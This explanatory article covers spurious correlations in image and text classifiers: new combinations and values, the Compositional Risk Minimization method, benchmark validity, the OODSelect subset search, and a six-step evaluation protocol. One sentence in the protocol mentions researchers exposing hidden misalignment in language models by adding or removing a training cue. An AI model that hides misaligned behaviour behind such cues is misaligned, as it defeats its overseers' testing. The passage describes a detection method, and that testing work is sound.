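Most of the image and text results so far are worst-group accuracies on standard test sets. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki et al., 2024) points out that every group in these test sets also appears in the training set. The Waterbirds test set, for example, contains a larger share of waterbirds on land than the training set does. A higher worst-group accuracy therefore shows that a model copes better with new proportions of familiar groups, but gives little evidence of how it handles combinations of features, or values of a feature, that it has never seen.

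### New proportions, new combinations and new values

A classifier can handle new proportions perfectly and still fail on new combinations and new values. Take the rule 2b + g from the first section, where b is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, g is +1 for water and −1 for land, and a positive score means "waterbird". Suppose the training images include clear birds on both backgrounds but half-hidden birds (b = +0.4 or −0.4) only on their usual background. The rule classifies all of these images correctly.

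| Test set | Waterbird | Landbird | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New proportions: clear birds, half of them on the unusual background | +3 or +1 | −3 or −1 | 100% |
| New combination: half-hidden birds on the unusual background | 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 (wrong) | −0.8 + 1 = +0.2 (wrong) | 0% |
| New value: clear birds on snow, which the network treats as extreme land (g = −3) | 2 − 3 = −1 (wrong) | −2 − 3 = −5 | 50% |

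The standard Waterbirds test resembles the top row, and a developer who ran only that test might conclude that the background no longer mattered.

Mahajan and colleagues made the standard benchmarks harder by removing one group from the training and validation data and leaving the test set unchanged. They repeated this for each group and averaged the results. The table gives worst-group accuracy with all groups present, then with one missing. CRM is their own method.

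| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.3 → 43.0 | 52.0 → 39.0 | 63.0 → 60.5 | 68.0 → 7.5 |
| Group DRO | 87.3 → 42.3 | 91.0 → 67.8 | 80.7 → 63.8 | 57.0 → 34.3 |
| CRM | 86.0 → 78.7 | 89.0 → 81.8 | 74.7 → 73.4 | 74.7 → 58.7 |

On Waterbirds, group DRO's 25-point lead over ordinary training vanished. Group DRO cannot reduce the loss on a group that has no training examples.

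CRM trains a classifier to predict both the bird and the background, and assumes that each contributes its own separate term to the score. The score for the missing group then follows from the other three:

waterbird on land = waterbird on water − landbird on water + landbird on land.

The landbird and water terms cancel, leaving the terms for waterbird and land. The method needs background labels. Mahajan and colleagues proved that it can extend only to combinations that such sums can produce. A kind of background that never occurred in training has no term, so CRM cannot help with new values.

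Balancing doesn't seem to help with new values either. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets. Fitting the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on average on datasets where the main problem was a spurious correlation, but lowered it by 0.4 points on datasets whose test sets contained values missing from the training data, such as new backgrounds.

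It is hard to know whether a test value is new to a pretrained model. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) compared CLIP models trained only on natural images with CLIP models trained on the same number of images, some of which were renditions, such as drawings. The natural-image models did much worse on renditions, so part of CLIP's apparent ability to extrapolate to renditions came from training on them.

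### How far benchmarks agree

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the method a developer would choose depends heavily on the benchmark used. In results published by Yang and colleagues, last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second-worst on NICO++. Across methods, scores on these two benchmarks were negatively correlated, and even scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated.

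Some of this disagreement may be noise. When Yang and colleagues withheld all group labels, last-layer retraining scored highest on both Waterbirds and NICO++, but its NICO++ score had a standard deviation of nearly four points across runs. In Bell and colleagues' own runs, LISA came first on Waterbirds.

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. First, ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others, since otherwise there is nothing to fix. Second, the benchmark should have discriminative power, meaning that different methods get different worst-group accuracies. Third, it should have convergent validity, meaning that it ranks methods much as similar benchmarks do and agrees less with dissimilar ones.

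Checking convergent validity requires a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues train one model in the ordinary way and another with group reweighting, then calculate

K = log [P(worst group's labels | reweighted model) / P(worst group's labels | ordinary model)].

A high K means that discouraging use of the spurious feature makes the correct labels in the worst group much more likely. K reflects how easily the model can learn each feature, as well as the correlation. Adding noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds lowered K, and adding noise to the birds raised it. K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, −0.15 for MultiNLI and −0.47 for NICO++, so spurious correlations are probably not the main difficulty in the last two.

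ImageNetBG, a set of photographs in nine broad classes, failed all three requirements. After ordinary training, the standard deviation of accuracy across its groups was only 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds. MultiNLI met the first two requirements but lacked convergent validity, as did a control dataset of animals and plants from Asia and Europe, which Bell and colleagues built so that region would be of no practical use to the model. Waterbirds and CelebA met all three. Because MultiNLI lacked convergent validity, group DRO's nine-point lead over subsampling there may have little to do with reliance on negation words.

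They advise developers to calculate K for a new dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that does best on it. They tested this advice on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the new one, and compared it with two alternatives. These were group DRO, the best method on average over all benchmarks, and resampling to equal groups, the best on average over the valid ones. The advice gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, including one tie.

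However, by the published figures, following the advice would have averaged 71.8% over the eight datasets, compared with 72.3% for always resampling and 71.5% for always using group DRO. Most of the shortfall comes from MetaShift, where the advice did 7.7 points worse than resampling. The match there was poor, since MetaShift's K was 0.18 and the nearest benchmark's was 0.80. Matching by K may be worthwhile when a close match exists, but resampling is a sensible default. Calculating K also requires group labels.

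A newer comparison, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026), got a different ranking under different conditions. It used small image datasets with extremely strong correlations, which were also present in the validation data. Methods that use explanations of the network's decisions generally beat group DRO and last-layer retraining. The most consistent of these adds counterfactual examples to the training set. Bender helped develop that method, so a test by another group would be useful.

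### What averages hide

On many benchmarks with shifted data, models that are more accurate in-distribution are also more accurate on the shifted test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, also found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as specialised methods on seven datasets. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the test sets lack the changes in spurious correlation that would do harm. If they are right, these results do not show that spurious correlations rarely do harm in practice.

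Overall accuracy on a shifted test may also hide such changes. Suppose model A is 80% accurate in-distribution and model B 90%, and a shifted test has 100 images, in 30 of which a shortcut points to the wrong answer. On those 30, A gets 18 right and B, which relies more on the shortcut, gets 12. On the other 70, A gets 49 right and B gets 63. B therefore scores higher overall, 75% to 67%, even though it does much worse where the shortcut fails.

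Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such subsets without knowing the shortcut:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the same data and measure each one's in-distribution accuracy.
2. Record which shifted examples each model classifies correctly.
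3. Choose a subset size S and search for the S examples on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation, across models, with in-distribution accuracy.
4. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

There are far too many subsets to try them all. The search therefore gives each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

corr(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − Σ sⱼ)²,

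where the second term, scaled by λ, keeps the subset close to the chosen size. The table shows the largest subset for each dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or below.

| Dataset and shift | Correlation, all shifted examples | Size of subset | Correlation, subset | Correlation, random subset of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | 0.84 |
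| CivilComments, other demographic groups | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | 0.98 |
| Tumour slides, new hospital (no. 5) | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.80 |
| VLCS, objects from a new photo collection | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | 0.94 |
| Tumour slides, new hospital (no. 4) | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | 0.99 |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife at a new location | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | 0.90 |
| PACS, sketches instead of photos, paintings and cartoons | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.79 |

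The paper also gives a correlation of −0.60 for the X-ray subset. With 50,000 X-rays, the correlation was −0.83. So on about three quarters of the X-rays from the new hospital, models that did better in-distribution tended to do worse. The effect was much smaller on PACS, so searching for a subset does not automatically produce it.

The subsets are not simply the hardest examples, because when Salaudeen and colleagues selected the examples that models most often got wrong, small subsets usually had correlations near zero. The X-ray result also held when they searched with some network families and tested on others, though its strength changed.

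It is less clear what the subsets have in common. The wildlife subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, and one category of abnormality around the lungs appeared in 68% of the X-ray subset, compared with 61% of all X-rays from that hospital. Attempts to describe the subsets with language models gave inconsistent results. Wrong labels could also produce a negative correlation, because a more accurate model agrees with a wrong label less often. The X-ray datasets followed different annotation guidelines, so wrong labels may account for part of the effect there. OODSelect is therefore better for finding where a model gets worse than for proving that a spurious feature is responsible.

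### A test protocol

A developer who wants to show that new training data changed how a model extrapolates has to rule out several other explanations for a better score. Six checks cover the main ones:

1. Change only the spurious feature and measure how much the output changes, before and after the intervention. This rules out a model that has become better at recognising birds but relies on the background as much as ever. The scores matter as well as the labels, as the rule 2b + g shows. With a language model, the developer can ask the same question with and without a cue from the training data, which is how researchers exposed hidden misalignment. Someone should check that the edits leave the core feature intact.

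2. Run in-distribution, suppressed and reversed tests. A reversed test can expose reliance that a suppressed test misses, as it did with patient sex on chest X-rays. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a theoretical argument for tests in which the correlation is reversed or much weaker. But a reversed test alone can reward overcorrection. The rule b − 2g, which treats water as evidence *against* a waterbird, gets every bird on an unusual background right and every bird on its usual background wrong. Similar accuracy on all three tests rules out strong reliance in either direction, provided that the groups are about equally difficult.

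3. Leave a combination out of training and validation but keep it in the test, and test on some new values of the spurious feature. If the model still does well, its improvement can't be due only to seeing more of the rare groups.

4. Compare with the same amount of ordinary data. Otherwise, extra examples may explain the gain, as they did with the edited SNLI pairs. For subsampling, the fair comparison is a random subset of the same size. Training time and tuning effort should match too.

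5. Test other known shortcuts, to rule out a model that has swapped one for another. Other measures of performance can also get worse. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which means that more of their predictions of some class were wrong. In medical diagnosis, that could mean many false alarms.

6. Keep the final test apart from model selection. Suppose a developer tries 50 settings, each of which is really 80% accurate on the rarest group, and the validation set has ten examples of that group. Each setting has an 11% chance of getting all ten right, so if the results are independent, at least one setting will almost certainly look perfect. Delzer and Bender found that this scarcity made model selection unreliable in their experiments. A separate test set with many more minority examples rules out a score that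 is high only by luck, and it has to stay unused until the developer has fixed the method and its settings.
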